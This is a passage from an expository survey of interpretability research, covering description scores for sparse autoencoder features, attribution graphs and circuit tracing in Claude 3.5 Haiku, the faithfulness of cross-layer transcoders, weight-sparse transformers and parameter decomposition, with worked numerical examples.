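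The score tests descriptions on images that weren't used to write them, which makes it a better test of whether a description is true than how plausible it sounds. But the language model works only from captions. If the captions omit what a feature responds to, the feature gets a low score even if a person would recognize it at once. Average scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43 across 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision model and dataset. When the researchers shuffled the captions in one of these setups, the average fell to about zero, so the captions carry useful information.

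To validate the score, Chiaburu and colleagues had people do the same task with the images themselves. They kept the answers of 16 participants, who studied one feature for branches and one for water. Over 14 images, the language model's scores correlated with the participants' scores at 0.62 (95 percent confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). This suggests that images hard for the model are also hard for people. With only two features, the experiment can't show that the score ranks features as people would.

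The participants' answers also show that naming a feature is easier than predicting its activations. Most people correctly identified branches and water, but their predictions had average correlations of only 0.51 and 0.63 with the actual activations. The language model's correlations were 0.66 and 0.88.

Chiaburu and colleagues then compared their score with six standard measures of sparse autoencoders, such as reconstruction accuracy, sparsity and the overlap between directions, and found no strong correlation with any of them. Only three pairs of the standard measures were strongly correlated with each other, and two of those correlations were the opposite of what the theory behind sparse autoencoders predicts. A dictionary that scores well on one measure may therefore score badly on another.

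Whether a dictionary improves on the original neurons depends on the measure. In the last layer of DINOv2, dictionary features had an average description score of 0.35, compared with 0.28 for the model's original dimensions. But the monosemanticity score, which measures how similar the images that activate a feature are, was higher for the original dimensions (0.060) than for the dictionary features (0.050).

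### Changing one attribute at a time

A more direct way to test a description is to change what it names and leave the rest of the image alone. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, using photographs that people had already labeled. For each label, such as a striped belly on a bird, they found up to three features that together fired on nearly the same photographs that had the label. They then used an image generator to edit photographs, for example turning a plain belly into a striped one.

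Features that respond to stripes should switch on after this edit, and features that respond to plain bellies should switch off. Suppose in 100 such pairs, the stripe features switch on 50 times and off 10 times, an average change of 0.4. The plain-belly features switch on 5 times and off 35 times, an average change of −0.3. The score is the difference, 0.4 − (−0.3) = 0.7. If the features matched the label only because striped birds tend to sit on certain branches, the edit would hardly affect them and the score would be near zero.

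Klotz and colleagues tested this score and several others on trained autoencoders, an untrained one and random activations. The editing score fell almost to zero without training. The monosemanticity score hardly changed, and a measure of how well an autoencoder preserves similarities between images was higher for the untrained autoencoder than for the trained ones. Standard measures may agree so poorly partly because some of them barely depend on whether an autoencoder has learned anything.

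In TopK autoencoders trained on bird photographs, the match between features and labels improved as the dictionary grew to 2,048 directions, but the editing score peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. The larger dictionaries contained features that fit the labels well without responding to the labeled attribute. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes, although they tested at most 4,096 directions, far fewer than the 32,000 in the DINOv2 dictionary. Their method also needs a list of labels, so, like Network Dissection, it gives no credit to a feature whose concept isn't on the list.

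## Circuits in language models

Researchers can check a vision model's features by looking at pictures, but a language model works with text. It divides the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next token. Most language models are transformers, with the same attention and MLP steps as a vision transformer. Researchers had to replace several of the tools they had used on InceptionV1 before they could trace circuits in language models.

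### New tools for text

Feature visualization changes pixels by tiny amounts along a gradient. Text can't be changed this way because tokens are discrete, so researchers mostly use dataset examples instead. For each feature, *Circuit Tracing* displays passages that activate it to different degrees, together with the output tokens that it most directly promotes or suppresses. The token list comes from the weights and shows an effect of the feature, while the passages show only what tends to accompany it. In a study of addition, the passages led even the researchers who built the display to think that a feature represented sums ending in 5, when it was actually for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

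Single neurons were a poor starting point because most neurons in language models have several meanings. Sparse autoencoders find directions with clearer meanings, but Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, point out that each direction usually combines a very large number of neurons. Each neuron has its own nonlinearity, so the effect of one direction on another changes with the input. The paper instead uses transcoders, which bypass the neurons.

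Attention was the hardest problem because attention weights change with every text. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic used the original model to calculate these weights for one text and then treated them as constants.

### A replacement model for one prompt

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied these tools to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with 30 million features and replaced the model's MLPs with it.

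This replacement model is only a rough copy, because its errors build up from layer to layer. *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on methods, tested replacements for a smaller model with 18 layers and found that the best one predicted the same next token as the original in 50 percent of cases. The test used only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80 percent confidence, which excluded the easiest ones.

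To study a single prompt, the researchers correct these errors by running the original model, recording the difference between each MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction, and adding that difference back as a constant called an error node. They also hold the attention weights and normalization scaling factors at their values from that run. The resulting local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. This match is not evidence that the explanation is right, because the error nodes would make the outputs match even if the features contributed nothing.

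The advantage is that contributions now simply add up. If a source feature s has activation a, its contribution to a later feature t is

A(s→t) = a · w(s→t)

where w adds up the effects of all direct paths from s to t, including those through the fixed attention weights. The input to t is the sum of all such contributions. In an invented example, a feature that promotes the word "Austin" gets 5 × 0.6 = 3 from a Texas feature, 4 × 0.5 = 2 from a feature for naming capitals, and 1 from an error node. Its total input is 6, and Texas supplies half. Activation times gradient was only an estimate in the middle layers of InceptionV1, but here the sum is exact within the local replacement model.

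An attribution graph shows these contributions as edges between nodes. The nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the likely output tokens. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so a pruning algorithm removes the nodes and edges with little influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and reduces the behavior explained by about 20 percent. A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

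### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could work out that Dallas is in Texas and then find the capital of Texas, or it could have memorized a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

Lindsey and colleagues inspected the features in the graph and grouped related ones by hand into supernodes. The Texas group included a feature that responds to text about law and government in Texas. Grouping it with other Texas features simplifies the graph but discards the legal part of its meaning, which is irrelevant to this prompt.

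In the simplified graph, Dallas features activate Texas features, which promote "Austin". Features for the word "capital" activate features for naming a capital, which also promote "Austin". Dallas features also connect directly to "Austin". The graph suggests that the model uses two-step reasoning and a shortcut at the same time.

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested its predictions on the original model. After settling on the labels and groups, they inhibited one group at a time by setting its features to a negative multiple of their usual activation. Inhibiting the Dallas group weakened the Texas group but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model answered with other state capitals. Inhibiting the features for naming a capital produced answers that weren't capitals.

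They also swapped the intermediate concept. They found a group of California features by replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the prompt. When they inhibited the Texas group and activated the California group on the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked with other places, although places that aren't US states needed stronger activation.

The swap is convincing because it changes only the middle step, and the answer changes as predicted. If the California features merely promoted words associated with California, "Los Angeles" would have been a likely answer too. Instead, the model combined the new state with the request for a capital. The dog-head circuit in InceptionV1 never had a comparable test. However, the swap doesn't show how much of the original answer came from the two-step path and how much from the shortcut.

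### How much the graphs explain

Anthropic's researchers got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and Lindsey and colleagues say even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a normalized reconstruction error of 21.7 percent and averaged 235 active features per token.

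Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. Suppose the answer gets 80 percent of its input from one feature and 20 percent from an error node, and that feature gets 75 percent of its own input from the prompt's tokens and 25 percent from another error node. The replacement score is the share of influence that can be traced back to the tokens, here 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. The completeness score gives partial credit by averaging the share of each node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, weighted by the node's influence on the answer. Here it is (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.75) / 1.8 ≈ 0.78.

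For one prompt, *Circuit Tracing* reports a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80 with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), compared with 0.37 and 0.78 when each layer had a separate transcoder. More recently, *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reported 0.617 and 0.902 for a new type of CLT tested on 100 prompts. The two papers' results aren't directly comparable because the models and prompts differ, but both replacement scores leave more than a third of the influence unexplained.

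Error nodes can also hide the most important part of a computation. When the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware, using scrambled capitals and misspellings, it refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace why it refused.

Grouping features by hand adds another source of uncertainty, but it is necessary because the features are often too specific. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features became even more specific as the CLT grew. They also tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groups they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes another clustering method to reduce this manual work.

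Readable circuits may also leave out much of what matters. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Marks and colleagues built circuits from dictionary features. The circuits small enough to interpret had a faithfulness of only 0.21, where the full set of features scores 1.

### What fixed attention hides

Fixing the attention weights simplifies the calculation but leaves unexplained why the model attended to a particular word. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally", and the attribution graph traces this to the earlier "Sally". It doesn't show that attention selected that word because "Aunt" came before it, which is the interesting part of the computation.

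Asked a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose option B, 1945. The attribution graph traced the answer to the letter B but didn't show how the model recognized 1945 as correct. *Circuit Tracing* acknowledges that this limitation makes many graphs essentially useless.

Anthropic's researchers responded four months later with *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025), published on their website, the Transformer Circuits Thread. An attention score depends on two positions at once, so they explain it with pairs of features, one from each position. In the example, a feature for "the current word is Aunt" could pair with one for "the previous word was Aunt" and direct attention to "Sally". The researchers added these pairs to their attribution graphs and used them to test hypotheses they couldn't test before. They still list many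 open questions about attention.

### A known circuit in GPT-2 Small

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested circuit tracing on a task whose mechanism researchers already partly understood. GPT-2 Small, a much older and smaller language model, can complete sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a plausible year. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien found MLP neurons that together suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones.

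Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features, which had a token accuracy of 59 percent with an average of 79 features active. The researchers built an attribution graph for a sentence with the starting year 1711 and selected the features that contributed most to the ten most likely answers. They then varied the starting year and calculated how much each feature directly promoted every possible answer.

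Several features promoted later years, as expected, but they behaved less tidily than the neurons. The most influential feature for the answer "18" mainly promoted numbers above 60, almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even for a war that began in 1790. Another feature contributed only when the starting year was 11, which looks more like a memorized case than a comparison. A third promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires.

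Unexpectedly, a feature that promotes even numbers after odd starting years also activates in ordinary text just before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons". Goodfire interprets it as a general feature for opposites.

The replication shows that another group can use the method to find relevant features without the specially designed experiments of the 2023 study, but not that the method recovers the known circuit. Goodfire selected all the features from a single prompt, which may have brought in irrelevant ones, and didn't ablate features to see whether the answer changed.

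Other groups have released software for building attribution graphs. In a joint review introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organizations report that the graphs for open models generally make sense, but some pieces are missing and others can't be interpreted. The open models are mostly small, and the mechanisms found in them are often less interesting than those in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

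### One prompt at a time

The joint review calls attribution graphs "execution traces" because each one describes a single run of the model. A graph for 57 + 39 shows how the model reaches 96 but not how it adds numbers in general.

*Circuit Tracing* examined features across all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and found parallel paths, some for the approximate size of the answer and one for its last digit. For 36 + 59, features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 activate a feature for that combination, which promotes answers ending in 5. Another path indicates that the answer is near 92, and together they give 95. When the researchers inhibited the features for "ends in 6", the model answered 98, with the right tens digit but the wrong last digit.

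They call the feature for the combination of 6 and 9 a lookup table feature. The model needs intermediate steps of this kind because a feature that adds up separate contributions from two numbers can't detect their sum directly. Suppose a feature fires whenever its input f(x) + g(y) is positive, and it fires for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Then

[f(1) + g(4)] + [f(2) + g(3)] = [f(1) + g(3)] + [f(2) + g(4)] > 0

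At least one of the brackets on the right must be positive, so the feature also fires for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, even though neither equals 5.

This account of addition may still miss the model's overall method. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that language models represent numbers on a helix and add them using something like trigonometry. Attribution graphs show separate features for different combinations of numbers, but not the helix. The joint review describes this as transcoders "shattering" a geometric structure, which resembles the tiling of curves in InceptionV1.

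### Circuits that belong to the replacement

A more serious objection is that the replacement may compute the right answer in a different way from the model. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (2025), also on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, demonstrates this with absolute values. Two neurons can compute the absolute value of x as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but a transcoder trained to imitate them can learn a different mechanism.

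*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows that cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) are particularly prone to skipping steps. The researchers built a two-layer network that determines whether exactly one of a and b is true and exactly one of c and d is true. The first layer handles each pair, and the second combines the results. They then trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reproduced the network's outputs perfectly without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features worked as a lookup table, with one feature for each of the four inputs that make the statement true. The original network fails without its second layer, so the CLT's circuit misrepresents how the network computes its outputs.

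The sparsity penalty causes this because it depends on the combined length of all the vectors that a feature writes to later layers. If an active feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers, the combined length is √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41. If two features each write one such vector, the lengths add up to 2. Extending an early feature to another layer therefore adds less to the penalty than activating a second feature later.

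There is indirect evidence of the same tendency in real models. In graphs for the language model Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contributions to the output came from a CLT's first two layers, whereas separate transcoders for each layer spread the contributions fairly evenly across layers. Nobody knows the true circuits in Gemma, so this doesn't prove that the CLT's circuits are wrong.

CLTs are also useful partly because they skip layers. On a prompt about Copenhagen, separate transcoders produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, which a CLT reduced to features in its first layer. But the separate transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the CLT's graph hid.

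If a CLT is biased towards skipping steps, the direct connection from Dallas to Austin in the Dallas prompt is less trustworthy than the path through Texas. The CLT could produce a false shortcut by collapsing the two steps into one. Its training does not similarly favor adding a false Texas step, and swapping Texas for California provides independent evidence for that step.

Anthropic's researchers had already acknowledged that a CLT might not use the model's own mechanisms, so they tested the graphs by intervention. In the 18-layer model, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature. When they changed activations in both the local replacement model and the original, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over more layers.

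These tests are less strict than they sound. Lindsey and colleagues usually changed whole groups of features and chose the layer where the intervention had the largest effect. With their method, some effects on earlier features agree with the graph automatically. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output, such as the switch from "Austin" to "Sacramento".

### Sparse autoencoders on practical tasks

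In a 2025 report from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders were useful for a task unrelated to interpretability. They tried to detect harmful user requests, even when the request included a jailbreak, which is text designed to get around the model's safeguards. They compared autoencoder features with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the model's activations and learns the weights from labeled examples.

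The researchers expected the autoencoder to have an advantage on unfamiliar data, because a classifier that uses only a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training examples. They trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from different sources, with jailbreaks absent from training.

The linear probe was nearly perfect on both familiar data and new prompts. A single autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training examples. About 20 features together did well on familiar data but distinctly worse on the new prompts. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions also did worse than one trained on the original activations, which suggests that the autoencoder discards relevant information.

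After this and other negative results, the team made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. It also doubted that related methods, including transcoders, would transform the field soon. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a 2025 conference paper, likewise found that classifiers using autoencoder features did not consistently outperform simple baselines.

Automatic interpretability scores may have made autoencoders look better than they are. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) trained autoencoders on language models with random weights. In many settings, the features of these autoencoders scored similarly to features from trained models. A high score therefore doesn't show that a feature reflects anything the model learned.

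O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, attribute some of the weaknesses to training on text that is too broad, which leads an autoencoder with a limited number of features to learn common, generic patterns. They trained theirs only on medical text so it could use its capacity for medical concepts. This may help in a known domain, but Smith and colleagues' partial success with conversations suggests it won't always be enough.

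A stronger reply is that the two kinds of method have different uses. A linear probe needs labeled examples of a concept chosen in advance, whereas autoencoders and attribution graphs can suggest concepts that nobody was looking for. Smith and colleagues benefited from this when their autoencoder revealed accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, which they then removed. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found that simpler methods could also detect such problems, so even this advantage is uncertain. None of these experiments tested tracing intermediate steps, as in the Dallas example.

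### Work on newer models

Researchers have since used attribution graphs to test whether language models plan ahead. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it began the second line. Inhibiting the features for "rabbit" made the model write a different line ending in "habit". Lindsey and colleagues found such features in about half the poems they examined.

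*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses feature circuits to study this kind of planning in other models. Its analysis requires that a feature for the planned word be active before the model writes the word, and that the feature affect what the model writes. The second condition excludes features that predict the ending without influencing the line.

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) traced circuits in models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In the smallest model, the replacement model agreed with the original on 98.7 percent of tokens. *Circuit Tracing* reported only 50 percent, but its test excluded prompts on which the model was confident. The 2026 study found no circuit for extracting information in the smallest model, and took the high agreement as evidence that a poor replacement model wasn't the reason. Agreement on outputs can't fully rule out a poor replacement,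 because a replacement can give the right answers by a different mechanism.

Some of Anthropic's latest research takes other approaches. According to RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automated copy of the company's research feed, an April 2026 study found representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that influence its outputs. In May, researchers trained Claude to translate its internal activations into ordinary language. This fits the 2025 team's expectation that CLTs would not be the best long-term method. Also in May, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) reported preliminary evidence in *Circuits Updates* that a feature's connections to later features predict whether changing it will alter the model's behavior.

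### Images, proteins and shared features

Circuit tracing has also returned to images. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to Gemma 3 4B, which accepts both pictures and text. Human experts derived the final circuits from the graphs. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies it to the image generator FLUX.1. Its researchers replaced 32 MLPs with transcoders, without error nodes, and tested the modified model on 512 prompts. It produced recognizably the same images as the original. The test is demanding because errors could build up over all the layers and four rounds of generation.

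Researchers have also trained sparse autoencoders on protein language models, which process sequences of amino acids much as other language models process words. Biologists have already labeled the binding sites and structural motifs of many proteins, so researchers can compare the features an autoencoder finds with labels made independently of the model. A match is still only a correlation and doesn't reveal a circuit.

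Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, used features from language models to describe images. In the systems they studied, a vision model converts a picture into tokens, and a small trained layer called a projector translates these for a language model. They trained the projector both to help the language model answer correctly and to produce tokens that an autoencoder trained only on text could reconstruct. The existing text labels of the autoencoder's active features could then serve as descriptions of parts of the picture. On average, these labels matched the picture's contents more than three times as often as they did without the reconstruction goal.

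How well a label matched a location depended on the vision model. With Gemma 2 2B as the language model, the most active token for an object's feature lay within that object 93 percent of the time with DINOv2, but only 20 percent with CLIP. This test used features from the language model and considered only the strongest token for each one, so the result is compatible with DINOv2's "Elsewhere" concepts, which fire everywhere except on the animal they depend on.

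The researchers also edited individual tokens. Subtracting the direction for "dog" from the tokens that cover a dog, or adding the direction for "cat", could change the system's description from a running dog to a running cat. These edits improved results by 35 percent for removing objects and 47 percent for replacing them, compared with the best methods that used only vision features.

The edits show that the language model uses these directions when it describes an image. Because training pushed the image tokens towards the text features, the edits don't show that vision and language models learn the same features on their own. When training didn't do this, image tokens came to fit the text features in the later layers of Gemma, but not in Llama 3.1 8B.

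## Language models trained to have few connections

Researchers can train a network that doesn't form mixed neurons, as *Zoom In* suggested, instead of separating them in a finished network. In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained language models in which nearly all the weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. This makes a model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons, because every extra neuron uses up scarce connections.

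### Training with most weights at zero

The models are transformers similar to GPT-2 that predict the next token of Python code. After every training step, the procedure keeps the largest weights in each matrix, ignoring their signs, and sets the rest to zero. With a limit of two weights, a matrix containing 0.9, −0.05, 0.3 and −0.7 becomes 0.9, 0, 0 and −0.7. A weight set to zero still receives updates, so a large enough update can make it nonzero again. The limit starts at all the weights and falls gradually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 remains.

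The researchers also limited how many activations could be nonzero, usually to a quarter of them at each location. They kept one dense component, a table that scores each possible next token based on the current one. Without it, the few remaining weights would have to store which tokens often follow each other.

### Isolating a circuit by pruning

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible completions. One task is to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark, and another is to choose between one and two closing brackets at the end of a list. They then looked for the smallest part of a model that could do each task.

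The parts, or nodes, are very small: a single neuron, a single channel of an attention head, or a connection point where a layer reads from or writes to one entry of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The pruning algorithm gives every node an on-off switch and fixes the activation of each switched-off node at its average over the training text. It then searches for the switch settings that minimize

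task loss + λ × number of nodes left on

A switch jumps between off and on, so it has no useful gradient. The algorithm uses the slope of a smooth curve instead. The target is usually a task loss of 0.15, which a model reaches if it always gives the right completion a probability of about 86 percent.

For comparison, the researchers pruned a dense model, one with ordinary weights, that predicted code equally well. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits had about a sixteenth as many edges. Counting edges favors sparse models, because ten nodes connected to ten others have 100 edges in a dense model but only about 10 if a tenth of the weights remain. But a later replication counted nodes and found smaller circuits on two of three tasks, so the difference isn't only due to the missing weights.

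Gao and colleagues also ran the reverse test, ablating only the circuit's nodes. This severely damaged the model's performance on the task.

### How one model closes a string

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and works in three steps:

1. Two neurons in the first MLP process the token that opens the string. Through them, entry 985 of the residual stream becomes positive after either kind of quotation mark. Entry 460 becomes positive after a double mark and negative after a single one.
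2. At the end of the string, an attention head in layer 10 multiplies a number from the current token, the query, by a number from each earlier token, the key. It attends most to the token with the largest product. The query is constant and the key comes from entry 985, so the head attends to the opening mark.
3. The head copies a third number, the value, from that token to the current one. The value comes from entry 460, so a positive result promotes a double closing mark and a negative result a single one.

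Unlike the attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, this circuit explains why the head attends where it does, and it applies to every string in the task instead of a single prompt. However, 32 of the 41 edges connected to its two neurons and its attention channels play no part in this task. Only some of the nodes have a single meaning across the whole training text.

A second circuit counts brackets. One attention head averages an open-bracket signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with 2 open brackets in 10 tokens gives 0.2, so the model correctly closes it with two brackets. If the list grows to 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05, and the model would be expected to mistakenly close it with only one. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would likewise be expected to make the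 model close a flat list with two brackets instead of one.

Gao and colleagues tested both predictions on the unpruned model, and it made both errors. This is better evidence than a small circuit with a low loss, because the pruning algorithm never used these inputs. But the published diagram simplifies the circuit by leaving out 59 attention channels and neurons with 1,217 edges, and the researchers doubt that anyone could trace it without examples of the task. They chose three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, spending about a day on each.

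### The price of sparse weights

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Part of the difference arises because graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, which scattered nonzero weights prevent. Gao and colleagues think better software could reduce the difference but not eliminate it.

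Making a model of fixed size sparser produces smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both, since each neuron then has fewer connections and training can choose from more possible connections. The researchers tested between 0.9 and 14.8 million nonzero weights, in models with up to 1.9 billion weights in total. They had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. A year later, the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes this as a challenge.

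### Linking a sparse model to a dense one

Because training this way takes so much compute, Gao and colleagues don't expect anyone to train a leading model with it. They want to use sparse models to explain dense ones instead, so they trained a sparse model together with "bridges" to an existing dense model. At each attention and MLP step, one bridge translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and another translates them back. During training, they also run hybrids that start in one model and finish in the other, and push the hybrids' predictions towards the dense model's.

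To test the bridges, the researchers gave the dense model a double-quoted string. They calculated the change that would make the sparse model's node for quotation mark type indicate a single mark, then used a bridge to translate this change into the dense model's activations. The dense model's probability of a single mark rose steeply. A similar change to a node that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

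Both experiments used the same small, four-layer dense model. They suggest that it contains the same features, but not that it computes them with the same circuit. Whether two models appear to share a circuit can also depend on how researchers compare them. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained dense and sparse versions of a larger transformer on short logical proofs. The circuits appeared to share most of their ten highest-scoring attention heads. But many heads had equal scores, and the overlap fell sharply when the researchers broke these ties at random. Groups of connections overlapped little, sometimes hardly more than by chance.

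### Interpretable but perhaps unfaithful

The most direct criticism concerns the pruning. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained two-layer models on simple English stories and replaced the Python tasks with three new ones:

| Task | Example | Correct completion |
|---|---|---|
| Match a pronoun to a name | "when leo ran to the beach," | "he" |
| Match a pronoun to the first of two names | "when rita was at the house, alex hugged" | "her" |
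| End a sentence | "why do you want that key" | "?" |

All three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on the first two tasks, and two of them did on the last. The circuits also looked interpretable. Drori then changed the first task so that the correct completion was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. No model would have learned this rule from stories, yet pruning found a circuit that followed it with over 95 percent accuracy, so pruning can assemble a mechanism that the model never used. This circuit had about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real task.

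Pruning also changed how individual nodes behaved. One attention head attended strongly to the name in the full model but to every token equally in the pruned model. The circuit still worked because the remaining value nodes responded almost only to names. Another node responded to male names in the full model and to female names in the pruned one.

On the second task, pruning could produce a circuit that behaved differently from the full model. Drori pruned with sentences in which the two people had opposite genders, so a circuit could use the gender of the first name or simply reverse that of the second. The full model was right 81 percent of the time when both had the same gender, so it was not just reversing the second. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, and many of these produced a circuit that only reversed the gender of the second name.

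### Zero or average

These results depend partly on what replaces a deleted node. Gao and colleagues used its average activation (mean ablation), while Drori set it to zero because this usually gave smaller circuits. Suppose a node's activation varies between 4 and 6. Fixing it at 5 removes the information in its variation, but setting it to zero also gives later layers an input they never encountered in training. *Zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this* (2026) describes a case where the choice of replacement changed whether a single attention head appeared to drive a feature.

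Drori's experiments therefore test a variant of the original method. Drori acknowledged that mean ablation might have given more faithful but larger circuits, requiring about 100 nodes to match a pronoun to a name. A commenter with experience of similar experiments was surprised, having generally found that mean ablation gave smaller circuits.

Gao and colleagues had already defended mean ablation in their paper, arguing that unusual activations should harm a circuit much more often than help it, so the method is unlikely to make a model look too interpretable. The nonsense task weakens this argument, because pruning searches for the rare combinations that help rather than choosing nodes at random. Gao and colleagues also conceded that their circuits fail a stricter test, in which a supposedly irrelevant node may take any value it takes on the training text.

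Pruning can also make a circuit look better than it is by exploiting normalization, which divides the residual stream by its overall size. If the stream has size 10 and the circuit contributes 1 towards the right answer, the result is 0.1. If pruning shrinks the stream to size 2, the same contribution becomes 0.5. When Drori kept the divisor at its original value, the circuits became much larger. On sentences with two people of the same gender, this change improved the circuits of a wider model but, to Drori's surprise, worsened those of a narrower one.

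*Sparse but Not Simpler* addresses these objections in vision transformers. It limits the amplification and trains each circuit to match the model's own decisions, including its mistakes. After removing 70 or 90 percent of the weights, it found that class circuits contained far fewer weights but slightly more nodes, between 15.6 and 15.9 percent of the total compared with 15.0 percent in the dense model. The study removed weights from a finished model, so it doesn't contradict the results for models trained to be sparse, but it shows that having few weights isn't enough to make decisions simpler.

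Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights without pruning the model. They set one weight to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. They then tested the rule on new text by restoring the weight only where the rule applied. A weight passed if this recovered at least 75 percent of its effect and restoring it everywhere else recovered no more than 25 percent.

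| Model | Nonzero weights that reliably passed |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 0.4% |

For example, one weight in the first model matters at the words "import" and "from". Sparse training therefore makes individual weights easier to describe, and unfaithful pruning can't explain the difference. But most of the remaining weights still have no tested description, and a rule for when a weight matters doesn't explain what it computes.

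### Splitting the weights of a finished model

Parameter decomposition applies a similar idea to ordinary models. It splits their weights into simple parts, whereas sparse autoencoders split their activations. Researchers at Goodfire and elsewhere developed two versions in 2025, mainly on toy models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to a complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters.

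Their method writes each weight matrix as a sum of parts that read one direction and write another:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Training splits the original weights into parts that add up to them, with as few parts as possible necessary for any given token. A second network estimates which parts are necessary. The others must be removable in any combination, partly or completely, without changing the output, so an adversarial search tries to find the combination of removals that changes it most. If two parts contribute 3 and −3 to a score, removing both leaves the score unchanged but removing only one changes it, so both count as necessary. A commenter on Drori's post who works on parameter decomposition recommended the same adversarial search for pruned circuits, since ordinary pruning can rely on such cancellations.

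The decomposition has about 10,000 active parts, of which an average of 205 are necessary at each token. Keeping only these parts gives predictions about as good as the original model's when it was 12 percent of the way through training. The output held up reasonably well under 20 steps of adversarial search but broke down completely by 160, though Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness would be desirable. Unlike transcoders, the method also covers attention, where it found parts that work across several heads. The researchers used their findings to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions.

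In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a method that needs less compute, approximating a weight matrix as the product of two sparse ones. They applied it to single matrices in models with up to 27 billion parameters, and to all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small. After some further training, the GPT-2 version predicted text as well as a model trained to be sparse with the same number of nonzero weights, using 21 million tokens of text compared with that model's 2.9 billion.

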